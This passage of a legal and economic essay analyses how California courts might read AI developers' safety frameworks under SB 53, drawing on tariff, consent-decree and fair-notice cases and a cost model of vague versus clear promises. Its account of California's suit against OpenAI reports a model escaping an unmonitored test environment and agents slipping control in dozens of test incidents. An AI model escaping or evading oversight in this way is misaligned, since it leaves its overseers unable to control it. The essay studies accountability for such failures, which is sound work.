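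The office needs an interpretive rule less than a court does. If a framework promises "sufficient" safeguards, officials can ask the company what figure it uses, request documents and evaluate the model themselves. If the framework has a gap, they can rely on the Code or on the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But they are for breaching the act or refusing to cooperate with the office, so a broken framework promise would matter mainly as evidence that the developer had failed in its statutory duty.

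### Contracts that adopt a framework

A customer can become the missing counterparty by writing the framework into a contract. A hospital that buys access to a model might require the developer to "comply with its published safety framework". In California, a contract can adopt an outside document if it clearly refers to the document and the other side knows the document's terms or can easily find them. The framework's promises then become contract terms, and contra proferentem applies to them as it does to any others, with the developer as the drafter even if the hospital wrote the clause that adopts the framework.

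The contract should specify which version of the document it adopts. If it adopts the document "as updated from time to time", the developer could weaken its contractual duties without the other party's consent. Fixing the text on the date of signing would instead hold the developer to old promises, perhaps after the models they describe are no longer in use.

This kind of contract gives customers enforcement rights that they may have little reason to use. The hospital can sue for its own losses, but it has almost nothing to claim if a missed test harms nobody. Under the test California's Supreme Court set out in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a stranger harmed by the model would have to show that a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit people like them.

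Government buyers can also use the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Contractors used to argue that they could not have acted knowingly if their reading of an ambiguous rule was objectively reasonable. The US Supreme Court rejected that defense in *SuperValu* (2023), a case about the "usual and customary" prices that pharmacies reported to government health programs, and looked instead at what the pharmacies believed when they submitted their claims. So if a federal contract made payment conditional on compliance with a framework, a developer whose staff privately accepted the stricter meaning of "deploying" could not defend itself with a looser meaning that its lawyers found later. A developer that sincerely believed the looser meaning would still have a defense, which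 makes this rule milder than contra proferentem.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's wider safety practices. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays BBC and Guardian reports. The caption of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code section on public nuisance.

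A case with that caption could still involve SB 53. The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state treat a violation of almost any other law as a UCL violation, so the state could sue under the UCL over a breach of the duty to comply with a framework. It would then face the same questions about what the framework means. SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

The allegations in the complaint's introduction are closer to a deception claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models, and that these assurances were misleading. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The phrase "internal policies" could refer to the Preparedness Framework or to procedures that OpenAI never published.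 An unpublished procedure can't mislead the public by itself, but the state could use one to show that OpenAI knew its public assurances were untrue.

OpenAI could call "robust" monitoring puffery, or argue that no agreed standard exists for a secure test environment. A strict reading wouldn't help the state much because "robust" is so vague, but the state may not need one. OpenAI admits that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, and no reasonable meaning of "robust monitoring" covers that. The complaint also refers to missed warning signs in the weeks before the breach, and to models that OpenAI deliberately tested without the protections it builds into its public products.

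The number of incidents may depend more on interpretation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If reasonable readers took the public figure as a complete count, it misled them. OpenAI could answer that it had used a narrower definition in public or had promised to disclose only serious cases. Under the FTC's approach, either answer would fail if a significant minority of reasonable readers had understood the disclosure to be complete.

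The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a developer with no framework could face it too. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the community shares, and it alleges that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. The state could still use OpenAI's published warnings about dangerous cyber capabilities as evidence of what the company knew.

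Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so 200 violations by both would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation. But UCL violations can add up quickly when a company addresses the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. If a court counted each copy of a framework as a violation, a developer whose framework thousands of people download might face larger penalties under the UCL than under SB 53, the statute written for such frameworks.

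OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports on the breach, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. According to Bot Mutiny, Pusateri said most of the cases found so far were of low severity. These answers defend OpenAI's conduct, mostly since July, but don't offer another reading of its earlier assurances.

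### Florida and the advocacy groups

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, so the court may never have to interpret a safety framework. But Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of deception, so a ruling on OpenAI's general assurances of safety could show how judges apply the 1983 test to an AI company.

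In November, four advocacy groups (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL, seeking an injunction. In the opening pages of their complaint, the groups use the companies' words mainly as admissions. They quote executives on the chance of catastrophe and argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent it. A company that writes frankly about its risks gives such plaintiffs more to quote than one that publishes little.

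Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the UCL, and they must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. An advocacy group can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to counter the practice, as California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). If private plaintiffs based a UCL claim on SB 53, the developers would argue that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. The plaintiffs could answer that the act reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General. They could also cite *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), in which the same court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

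## Firms whose own filings were read against them, and the limit of fair notice

The closest precedent for reading a safety framework strictly when there is no contract comes from railroads and telephone companies. For much of the twentieth century, American carriers filed their prices and conditions with a regulator in a document called a tariff, which they then had to follow. In *AT&T Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that neither the carrier nor its customers could depart from the filed terms.

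Carriers often needed no approval for the wording of their tariffs. *Global Naps, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* describes a system in which tariffs from nondominant telephone companies took effect on one day's notice and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) presumed them lawful. SB 53 similarly lets a developer write its own text and then binds the developer to it. But a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required tariffs to contain "clear and explicit" explanations. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously", which concerns how easily people can find the document, not how precisely the developer writes it.

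Customers had to obey tariffs they had not written, so courts protected them when the wording was unclear. In *Christensen v. Northern Pac. Ry. Co* (1950), the Eighth Circuit held that a shipper's duty to follow a tariff depends on the tariff being clear, and that reasonable doubts go against the carrier. In *United States of America v. Missouri Pacific Railroad Company* (1958), the Fifth Circuit gave tariff words the meaning they would reasonably have for the shippers who read them. By the same test, a safety framework would mean what corporate customers, researchers and officials would reasonably take it to mean, even if the engineers who drafted it meant something else.

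### Gasoline or naphtha

Between 1916 and 1919, Gulf's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, received a petroleum liquid by rail from Oklahoma. From one of the loading points, the railroads charged 33 cents per 100 pounds for gasoline and 19.5 cents for "unrefined naphtha". The railroads carried the liquid at the naphtha rate. Federal prosecutors said it was gasoline and that Gulf had accepted an illegal discount, and a trial court convicted the company on 99 counts.

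In *United States v. Gulf Refining Company* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's reversal of Gulf's conviction. The Court reasoned that when two tariff descriptions fit a product equally well, the shipper is entitled to the one with the lower rate. Prosecutors therefore had to prove beyond reasonable doubt both that the liquid was gasoline and that it was not unrefined naphtha. They failed because the liquid was an unfinished product that Gulf blended into its gasoline, and nobody sold it as motor fuel.

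*Gulf Refining* is of limited use to California's Attorney General because Gulf was the customer. Courts resolve doubts about a tariff against the carrier that wrote it and doubts about a crime in favor of the accused, so both rules helped Gulf. In a suit under SB 53, the accused is the developer that wrote the text. The first rule would then favor the state and the second would favor the developer, and *Gulf Refining* doesn't show which rule should prevail.

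### Pacific Bell's waiting callers

A telephone case from California is more useful to the state. The company Z.I.P. used a Pacific Bell service that held incoming toll-free calls in a queue. Pacific Bell charged for the waiting time, and the two companies disagreed about whether Pacific Bell's tariffs allowed this. The regulator found the tariffs ambiguous and read them against Pacific Bell.

In *Z.I.P., Inc. vs. Pacific Bell* (1992), Pacific Bell objected that section 1654 of the Civil Code makes contra proferentem a last resort. The California Public Utilities Commission replied that the Civil Code's contract rules did not control the case. It was applying a regulatory rule from its own earlier decisions that gives the customer the lowest rate when a tariff is ambiguous. It also refused to hold a hearing on the facts, because the intention of a tariff's framers could not have controlling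 weight.

The Public Utilities Commission justified this by quoting one of its earlier rulings, which reasoned that binding a customer with unclear language would be "onerous and unjust" because the utility and the regulator settle the wording before the customer is involved. The public likewise has no part in drafting a safety framework, so a California judge could apply the same reasoning without treating the framework as a contract. But the commission had years of its own precedents to follow, and no court or agency has developed a similar rule for safety frameworks.

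Tariffs also differ from frameworks in the effect of omissions. A carrier can collect only the charges its tariff describes, so omissions hurt the carrier. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FCC Rules VoIP Provider May Not Collect Access Charges* describes how YMax, a telephone company affiliated with the provider of the MagicJack internet phone device, billed AT&T for connecting calls. The FCC ruled that the wording of YMax's tariff did not cover that traffic, so AT&T owed nothing. A framework contains the developer's duties, so omissions leave the developer with fewer of them.

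### Strained readings

Courts did not accept every reading that favored a customer. The Associated Press wanted to lease 175 teletypewriter channels from AT&T, whose tariff set special rates for the press. These were lower than ordinary rates for part-time use but higher for full-time use, at $1.45 per mile per month instead of $1.10. The AP asked for press rates on the 160 channels it meant to use part-time and ordinary rates on the 15 it meant to use full-time. It pointed out that the tariff applied press rates "only to" press services and that no clause limited the press to those rates.

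In *The Associated Press v. the Federal Communications Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit agreed that doubts about a tariff's meaning should be resolved against the carrier, but called this rule one of the "avenues of last resort". The court required any doubt to have a substantial basis in the ordinary meaning of the words, and found none. The tariff had two separate headings, and the special rates existed because press groups had asked to keep their old prices.

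General Mills lost a similar argument about snack food in *Penn Central Company v. General Mills, Inc* (1971). When a shipment filled one freight car and part of a second, the company accepted the standard rate on the first car but claimed a bulk discount on the second, because the tariff referred to the rate "applicable on entire shipment". In the example both sides used, the first car cost $178.20, and the second cost $105.30 on General Mills's reading or $128.70 on the railroad's. The Eighth Circuit confirmed that a tariff should be read strictly against the carrier that drafted it, but refused to adopt a strained reading. The court thought it absurd that, on General Mills's reading, a shipper could lower its average rate by choosing a quantity that almost filled the last car. A 60,000-pound shipment would cost 47.25 cents per 100 pounds, while an 80,000-pound one would cost more than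 50 cents.

The same limit applies to regulators. In the 2005 AT&T case, resellers of toll-free service tried to transfer nearly all their telephone numbers to another company without the purchase commitments that went with them. The FCC ruled that the tariff did not let AT&T refuse. The D.C. Circuit reversed because the FCC's reading would have made the transfer clause meaningless.

These cases would also count against the strained reading of OpenAI's phrase "all severity levels". They give less guidance on OpenAI's claim about what it meant by its misalignment clause. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, a court should not read a tariff strictly if that means ignoring a reasonable reading that matches the drafters' intent. California's regulator gave the drafters' intent little weight. OpenAI would want the Eighth Circuit's approach, and the Attorney General would want the California regulator's.

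### The bridge over the Charles River

In 1785, Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Charlestown and Boston. In 1828, the state chartered a second bridge, which started 264 feet from the first on the Charlestown side and later stopped charging tolls. The old bridge's income collapsed. Its owners argued that the state had implicitly promised not to allow a ruinous competitor, although the charter did not mention one.

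In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Charles River Bridge's owners and adopted an English rule that ambiguity in a bargain between a company and the public "must operate against the adventurers, and in favor of the public". In the English case, a canal company could charge boats that passed through its locks. A coal carrier used one level of the canal heavily without passing through a lock, so the company could collect nothing from it, even though the company had paid for the canal and wanted only a reasonable toll. About a century after the bridge case, the Court still resolved doubts about public grants in the government's favor, in a dispute over what the government owed a land-grant railroad.

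The Court based this rule on the public's interest in the outcome. It is not contra proferentem, because the legislature enacted the charter, though on the promoters' petition. The Court's reasoning could help California, since a judge who accepted it would not need to ask who wrote each phrase of a framework. But the rule stops a company from claiming privileges that its charter doesn't clearly grant. It has never obviously been a way to add to a company's duties, and a framework grants no privileges. The rule would fit better if a state began to license the release of dangerous models and a developer claimed that its license covered more than the words allowed.

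### Consent decrees and their four corners

In 1920, the US government sued the five largest meatpackers, including Armour, for trying to monopolize food. They settled the same day through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The decree barred Armour from "engaging in or carrying on" trade in a long list of groceries and from owning any interest in a firm that traded in them. Half a century later, the bus company Greyhound, whose subsidiaries ran restaurants and industrial canteens, bought most of Armour's shares. The government said the purchase defeated the purpose of the decree, which was to keep meatpackers out of the retail food business.

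In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument by four votes to three, holding that the decree stopped Armour from buying a grocer but not a grocer from buying Armour. The majority said courts must find a decree's scope "within its four corners" because the two sides had opposite purposes and the text records only what each managed to win. Armour had also given up its right to a trial in return for those terms. The Court cited a 1959 case in which it had refused to stretch a decree to serve the purpose of the laws behind it, although the government's "strained" reading was possible.

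The main reasons for the four-corners rule don't apply to developers' frameworks, because nobody negotiated their wording and no developer gave up a trial in exchange for it. A developer could argue that SB 53 reflects a compromise like the one behind the decree, in which companies accepted a duty to comply and kept control of the content, but that compromise produced the statute, not the frameworks. The Court's reasoning about omissions does carry over. The decree bound "successors and assigns" in one paragraph and omitted them in another, and the majority took the omission seriously. That reasoning would help the Midas Project, since OpenAI's misalignment clause contains no condition about autonomy.

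*Armour* would matter more if California's suit against OpenAI ended in a settlement, because the state would then have helped write the text and OpenAI would have given up its defenses to get it. California courts are not bound to treat a state settlement as federal courts treat a federal decree, but the state's lawyers would be unwise to accept a promise of "robust monitoring" and count on a judge to supply the details.

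| Text | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Who relied on it | What the firm stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's tariff | The carrier | Sometimes the regulator, sometimes nobody in advance | Customers, who had to follow it | The disputed charge |
| Bridge charter | The legislature, after the promoters' petition | The legislature | The bridge's investors and the traveling public | Its claim to a monopoly |
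| Consent decree | Both sides | A court | Both sides | Control of Armour, which Greyhound would have had to sell |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | The public, customers and officials | Up to $1 million per violation |

The tariff is the closest match in authorship and approval. The comparison is weakest on the sanction, because a carrier that lost a dispute over its tariff usually lost only money it had no right to charge.

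### Why penalties are different

Courts traditionally read laws that impose penalties narrowly, so that doubtful cases fall outside them. The tradition is weaker for civil penalties in California, where the state's Supreme Court observed in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996) that California courts had generally applied the rule to criminal statutes. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally also counts against a narrow reading. A developer has a better defense in fair notice, the principle that nobody may be penalized under a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. This principle rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which a state legislature can't remove.

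The leading example involves General Electric, which took apart old transformers containing PCBs, which are toxic and very persistent chemicals, at a workshop in Georgia. Workers rinsed each transformer with a solvent, and federal rules required GE to incinerate the dirty solvent. In 1987, GE began to distill the solvent first. It burned the contaminated tenth and reused the clean nine-tenths, though it still treated the reused solvent as contaminated waste that would eventually have to be burned. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the rules required GE to burn all the solvent immediately and fined it $25,000.

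In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of its own rules but set aside the fine against GE. It found the reading permissible, and courts at the time deferred to an agency's permissible reading of its technical rules even when another was better. (The Supreme Court narrowed that deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* in 2019.) The D.C. Circuit set aside the fine because a company acting in good faith could not have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and other public statements. One rule seemed to allow processing "for purposes of disposal", an EPA regional office had told another company that distillation needed no further permission, and the agency had changed its legal theory during the case.

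Lack of fair notice is the strongest objection to penalizing a developer on a strict reading. When contra proferentem decides a case, the developer's own reading was usually reasonable too, so the developer can say it could not be certain which reading a court would enforce. The state would then be relying on the rule in the cases where developers had the least notice.

Companies don't always win when they argue that they lacked fair notice. The D.C. Circuit (2010) upheld a ruling that Howmet had fair notice of how the EPA read the term "spent material" in its hazardous waste rules. A direct warning can also give notice, but it has to be definite. In GE's case, the EPA had written to the company in April 1987 that distillation "may" require a permit and asked for more information, and the court found the letter too tentative.

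### "You chose the words"

The Attorney General's best reply is that GE was interpreting rules the EPA had written, while a developer is interpreting its own text. The developer can remove doubt about "deploying" by writing "releasing to customers" instead, and it can amend its text at any time.

Mine safety law offers the closest test of that reply. A coal mine operator must prepare a ventilation plan, get the government's approval and follow it. On December 26, 1991, an inspector at Energy West's Deer Creek Mine in Utah measured 22,680 cubic feet of air per minute reaching a coal face, but the company's plan called for 30,000. Energy West, whose safety director had developed the plan, answered that the 30,000 figure applied only while miners were cutting coal. The figure appeared only on a diagram of water sprays, which the company said it needed only during mining, and other parts of the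 plan set lower amounts for idle periods. A judge found the plan clear and fined the company $20.

In *Secretary of Labor v. Energy West Mining Company* (1995), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission found the company's own plan ambiguous and sent the case back. The government's reading had to be reasonable, and the company had to have had fair notice of it. Because the government could enforce the plan like a regulation, the company was entitled to the same protection it would have under a regulation. The majority did not treat the company's authorship of the plan as a reason to reduce that protection. Commissioner Marc Marks disagreed, warning that a separate notice requirement would let operators escape liability whenever a question came up for the first time.

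The decision hurts the Attorney General's case, but the mine plan was less clearly the company's own work than a framework is. Government officials had to approve the plan, and the Labor Department said it had required the figure of 30,000. Under a later decision by a Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (2015) judge, the government may use an ambiguous plan's history and purpose to prove what "the parties" meant. A developer writes its framework without officials, so there is no shared meaning to find, and the argument for reading the framework against its author is stronger.

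The argument that a developer had fair notice because it wrote the commitment is strongest when the words have two distinct meanings and the developer could easily have excluded one. It is weaker for vague terms. If a court decided for the first time that "sufficient safeguards" meant a filter that stops 97 of every 100 dangerous requests, a developer whose filter stopped 95 could not have learned of that threshold from the framework it wrote.

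### A reading published in advance

The hardest case for the state is a developer that announces its interpretation before it acts. Suppose a company says publicly in January that "deploying" means release to customers, uses an unassessed model in-house in March and is sued in June. If its interpretation was reasonable and the Attorney General did not object in the two months before the company used the model, a fine would look much like the one in *General Electric*.

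The state could answer that a company that wants to change a promise should amend its framework, and that an explanation elsewhere leaves the original text in force. That is a good argument about what the framework required, but a weaker one for showing that the company should have expected a penalty. The Attorney General could improve the state's position by replying in February that California reads the promise to cover in-house use. SB 53 gives the office no power to make rules on the subject, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a clear warning from an enforcer can supply notice for the company's later conduct.

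OpenAI's position in February was weaker than this imaginary company's, because nobody could object to its interpretation of the misalignment clause before the release. By then it also knew of the other reading, although, like GE, it could know that a reading was possible without knowing that the state would enforce it. The text hurts OpenAI more. GE benefited because the EPA's interpretation would have left one of the agency's own rules with no purpose, whereas OpenAI's interpretation left an entry in its own appendix with almost no use.

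OpenAI would also have some difficulty under the mine commission's test for notice. Under that test, notice is adequate if a reasonably prudent person who knew the industry and the rule's protective purpose would have recognized the requirement, so sincerely believing otherwise is not enough. Some outside readers found the clause clear, which is evidence for the state, but the table's layout supported OpenAI. A court could reasonably decide the question of notice either way.

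A settled rule of interpretation would make the next case easier. Pacific Bell could hardly claim surprise, because its regulator had been reading ambiguous tariffs in the customer's favor for years. If developers knew before drafting that courts would choose the stricter of two reasonable meanings, they could predict how an ambiguous phrase would probably be read. No such rule existed when OpenAI wrote its framework in 2025.

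### Orders to comply

Fair notice limits punishment for past conduct much more than it limits orders about future conduct, because an order gives the company the notice it lacked. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "this case would be over" if the EPA had only told GE to follow its interpretation from then on.

Both kinds of sanction can appear in one dispute. In *Pattison Sand Company, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2011), a Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission judge threw out a citation issued after a roof fall at a sand mine, because the company had followed its newly approved roof plan and had no fair notice that more was necessary. The judge upheld a separate protective order that restricted access to the mine. Not every order is protective, however. In a case about Hecla's silver mine in Idaho, the Commission found the government's view of a testing rule reasonable but vacated an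 order that accused the company of already breaking it.

A court can also find a violation but cancel the fine. In *Rollins Environmental Services (NJ) Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the D.C. Circuit did this for Rollins, which had misread another unclear rule on PCBs. Rollins had not properly raised the constitutional argument, so the violation stood, but the judges treated the rule's uncertainty as a reason for leniency. GE did raise it and also escaped the finding of liability, so the EPA could not use the episode to justify heavier penalties later. The difference would matter to an AI developer because an official finding that it broke a safety promise may cost it more than $1 million.

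SB 53 provides for civil penalties, so California would probably have to seek a court order through another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could then adopt the strict reading of "deploying" and require the developer to assess its next model before any in-house use, without deciding whether the developer deserved a fine for its last model. If the developer then amended its framework, an order to follow the framework would require only what the new text promised. An order to carry out the assessment itself would still apply, but the developer would object that SB 53 leaves it free to change its own promises.

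## How a strict reading changes the choice between clear and vague promises

If California's courts announced that they would read unclear safety frameworks strictly, developers would revise their frameworks. They might make stronger promises, but they could also remove the ambiguity by promising very little. A calculation with invented numbers helps show which response would cost less and what would change the answer.

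### Three ways to write one clause

Suppose a developer has to state what it will do when a model crosses its biological threshold. Its current filter stops 90 dangerous requests in 100, and a better one would stop 99. It can write any of three clauses:

- Clear and demanding: "We will release the model only with a filter that stops 99 dangerous requests in 100."
- Clear and lenient: "We will release the model only with a filter that stops at least half of dangerous requests."
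- Vague: "We will release the model only with sufficient safeguards."

The wording matters if a model crosses the threshold and the developer wants to release it with the current filter. Under the demanding clause, the developer has to pay for the better filter. Under the lenient clause, it can release the model, but customers and critics will have faulted it for the low figure since it published the framework. Under the vague clause, it releases the model and risks a lawsuit.

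| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| t | Chance that this situation arises | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of the better filter, including delay | $50 million |
| R | Reputational cost of the lenient clause | $15 million |
| r | Reputational cost of the vague clause | $2 million |
| d | Chance that the state challenges the release | 0.4 |
| q | Chance that the court reads the vague clause strictly | 0.3 or 0.9 |
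| F | Penalty if it does | $1 million or $150 million |

The demanding clause costs tC on average, or $25 million, because the developer needs the better filter only half the time. The lenient clause costs R, or $15 million. The vague clause costs r + tdqF on average, because the developer pays the penalty F only if the situation arises, the state sues and the court reads the clause strictly.

| Average cost in millions of dollars | Demanding | Lenient | Vague, q = 0.3 | Vague, q = 0.9 |
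|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 1 | 25 | 15 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| F = 150 | 25 | 15 | 11 | 29 |

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. At that penalty, tripling the chance of a strict reading costs the developer $120,000. The developer keeps the vague clause, and would keep it even if a strict reading were certain. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley, before the legislature cut both by 90%. At q = 0.9, the original penalties would have raised the cost of the vague clause to $3.8 million and $7.4 million, still well below $15 million.

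With a penalty of $150 million, the rule of interpretation can change which clause the developer chooses. The vague clause is cheapest while q is below about 0.43, and above that the developer switches to the lenient clause. If the penalty is less than $65 million, the developer doesn't switch at any value of q.

The switch also depends on the state winning a penalty after it wins the argument about meaning. If the fair-notice defense succeeded in half of those cases, the vague clause would cost $15.5 million at q = 0.9, barely more than the lenient clause.

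### Clarity without stringency

The lenient clause makes the framework clearer but doesn't put a better filter on the model, and a rule about unclear wording directly rewards only clarity. The state may even be worse off, because a clause that promises to stop half of dangerous requests gives it nothing to sue over. Under the vague clause, once the situation arose, there was a 36 percent chance that the state would sue and obtain a strict reading, which might lead a court to order the better filter.

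The developer chooses the demanding clause if the lenient clause becomes too expensive or is prohibited. If the lenient clause cost $40 million in reputational damage, the demanding clause, at $25 million, would be the cheapest of the three options when q = 0.9. A law that barred filters below 99 would have the same effect by removing the lenient clause as an option. But neither change is enough without the strict reading, because at q = 0.3 the vague clause costs only $11 million and the developer would keep it.

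A strict reading can also make the public safer without making the promise clearer. The table assumes that a developer with a vague clause releases the model with its current filter. At q = 0.9 and F = 150, that would be a mistake, because once the situation arises, the average penalty is $54 million and the better filter costs $50 million. Buying the filter lowers the average cost of the vague clause from $29 million to $27 million, which is more than the demanding clause costs only by the $2 million in reputation. Suppose committing to a figure costs another $3 million, because the developer has to publish and justify every later change to it. If leniency is not an option, the developer will then keep the vague clause and install the better filter anyway, leaving the public safer but with no figure to check.

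### What leniency costs in practice

The reputational costs R and r are the hardest values to estimate. *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod 2010) describes an economic model of reputation by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high because buyers would otherwise shun them. The threat works because the market can observe the quality of past goods. But customers of an AI company can compare prices and speed much more easily than they can compare filters against biological misuse.

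Vague promises seem to have had few consequences for the companies that made them. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that none of the commitments specified what would count as satisfactory conduct. A critic can't easily show that a company broke such a promise, which keeps r low.

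The evidence on R comes from revisions to developers' safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Carelessness would probably have hidden both kinds at similar rates, so the difference suggests that companies expect a visible weakening to harm them and can often avoid that harm. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

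Suppose a lenient clause costs a developer $40 million if readers notice it, but readers notice only the 30 percent of weakened commitments that companies point out. The average cost is then $12 million, and the developer goes back to the lenient clause. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, so readers can see every change in the text. A company that does this gives up most of the $28 million reduction in average cost.

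### How a $1 million penalty could become a large one

SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation, and the state could try to count each promise, model or day as a separate violation, so a penalty of $150 million may be less remote than it looks. A developer would reply that breaking several promises is still one violation, because the penalty clause, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), describes a single failure to comply with the framework.

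At q = 0.9, the developer gives up the vague clause only if the state can collect the maximum penalty for at least 73 violations. Five skipped tests would raise the cost of the vague clause to only $2.9 million. If each day of a model's release counted as a violation, the total would reach 73 in under three months, but the penalty depends on severity, so a judge might award much less than the maximum for each day.

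Other laws could produce larger totals. Under California's UCL, penalties of $2,500 per violation would reach the necessary sum after about 29,000 violations. A penalty as large as the $302 million award against Johnson & Johnson would lead the developer to drop the vague clause even at q = 0.3. In Europe, a fine of 3 percent of turnover for breaching the AI Act would be $150 million for a company with turnover of $5 billion.

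The chance of a challenge matters as much as the penalty, because the formula multiplies them. California's suit against OpenAI followed a breach of another company's servers, but nobody may notice a weak filter that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If the chance of a challenge, d, were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the vague clause would cost $8.75 million at q = 0.9 and F = 150, and the developer would keep it.

### Court orders and the freedom to amend

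A court order can cost a developer far more than a penalty. Suppose a court that reads the clause strictly imposes the $1 million penalty and orders the developer to install the better filter. At q = 0.9, the vague clause costs about $11.2 million, still less than the lenient clause. If the court also stops sales of the model until the filter is ready, the developer switches to the lenient clause once the halt costs it about another $21 million. That is just over two weeks' revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's duties for large developers.

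Some plaintiffs want much longer halts. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies on November 12 asked the court to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act, described injunctions as one remedy available to the state's Attorney General.

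If the court orders the developer only to follow its framework, the developer can publish the lenient clause and comply with that. Losing the case then costs it $16 million for the penalty and reputational damage, instead of $51 million. The vague clause costs about $4.9 million on average, so the developer has no reason to write anything clearer until it loses. A later amendment doesn't cancel a penalty for past conduct, however.

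The developer could also amend earlier, by writing "sufficient safeguards" now and replacing the phrase with the lenient clause only if a model crosses the threshold. That would cost $9.5 million on average, less than publishing the lenient clause at the start, because half the time the developer would never need the clause. But critics might punish a promise weakened just before a release more severely than one that was always weak. The strategy would no longer be worthwhile if the late amendment cost more than $26 million in reputation.

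### Courts that misread clear promises

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that a court mistakenly finds a breach of a clear clause. Let e be that chance once the state has sued. The lenient clause then costs R + tdeF. With F = 150 and e = 0.1, its cost rises from $15 million to $18 million, and the developer still prefers it to a vague clause at $29 million. With e = 0.5, the lenient clause costs $30 million, and the developer goes back to preferring the vague clause.

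A developer's incentive to write clearly therefore depends on how differently courts treat vague and clear wording. With a penalty of $150 million, q has to exceed e by about 0.43 for the developer to choose clear wording. A court that can find an ambiguity in almost any sentence, as Boardman accused the Texas court of doing in the case about underground water, raises both q and e. Developers would then pay more but gain little by drafting more clearly.

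The size of e also depends on who decides. Judge Richard Posner (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation*, emphasized that doctrines of interpretation depend on who applies them, whether jurors, arbitrators or judges in different legal systems. A judge who sees one framework dispute in a career may misread a technical clause that a specialist would find plain. But judges decide UCL cases without a jury, and other developers would learn from the judges' written reasons which wording was clear enough.

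Kornhauser and MacLeod point out that when even a careful seller can fail, a very large penalty also leads it to spend too much on avoiding a breach. A developer that has promised 99 and worries that the state's test will produce 98.7 could make its filter block anything that resembles a question about pathogens, including questions from doctors and students.

### Developers that do not know the right figure

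A developer may write a vague promise because it does not yet know which safeguard a future model will need, rather than as a tactic. Suppose an honest developer intends to install whatever safeguard proves appropriate, which is equally likely to be a $10 million filter or a $90 million one. The situation the promise covers arises only half the time, so the developer expects to spend $25 million on safeguards however it words the promise.

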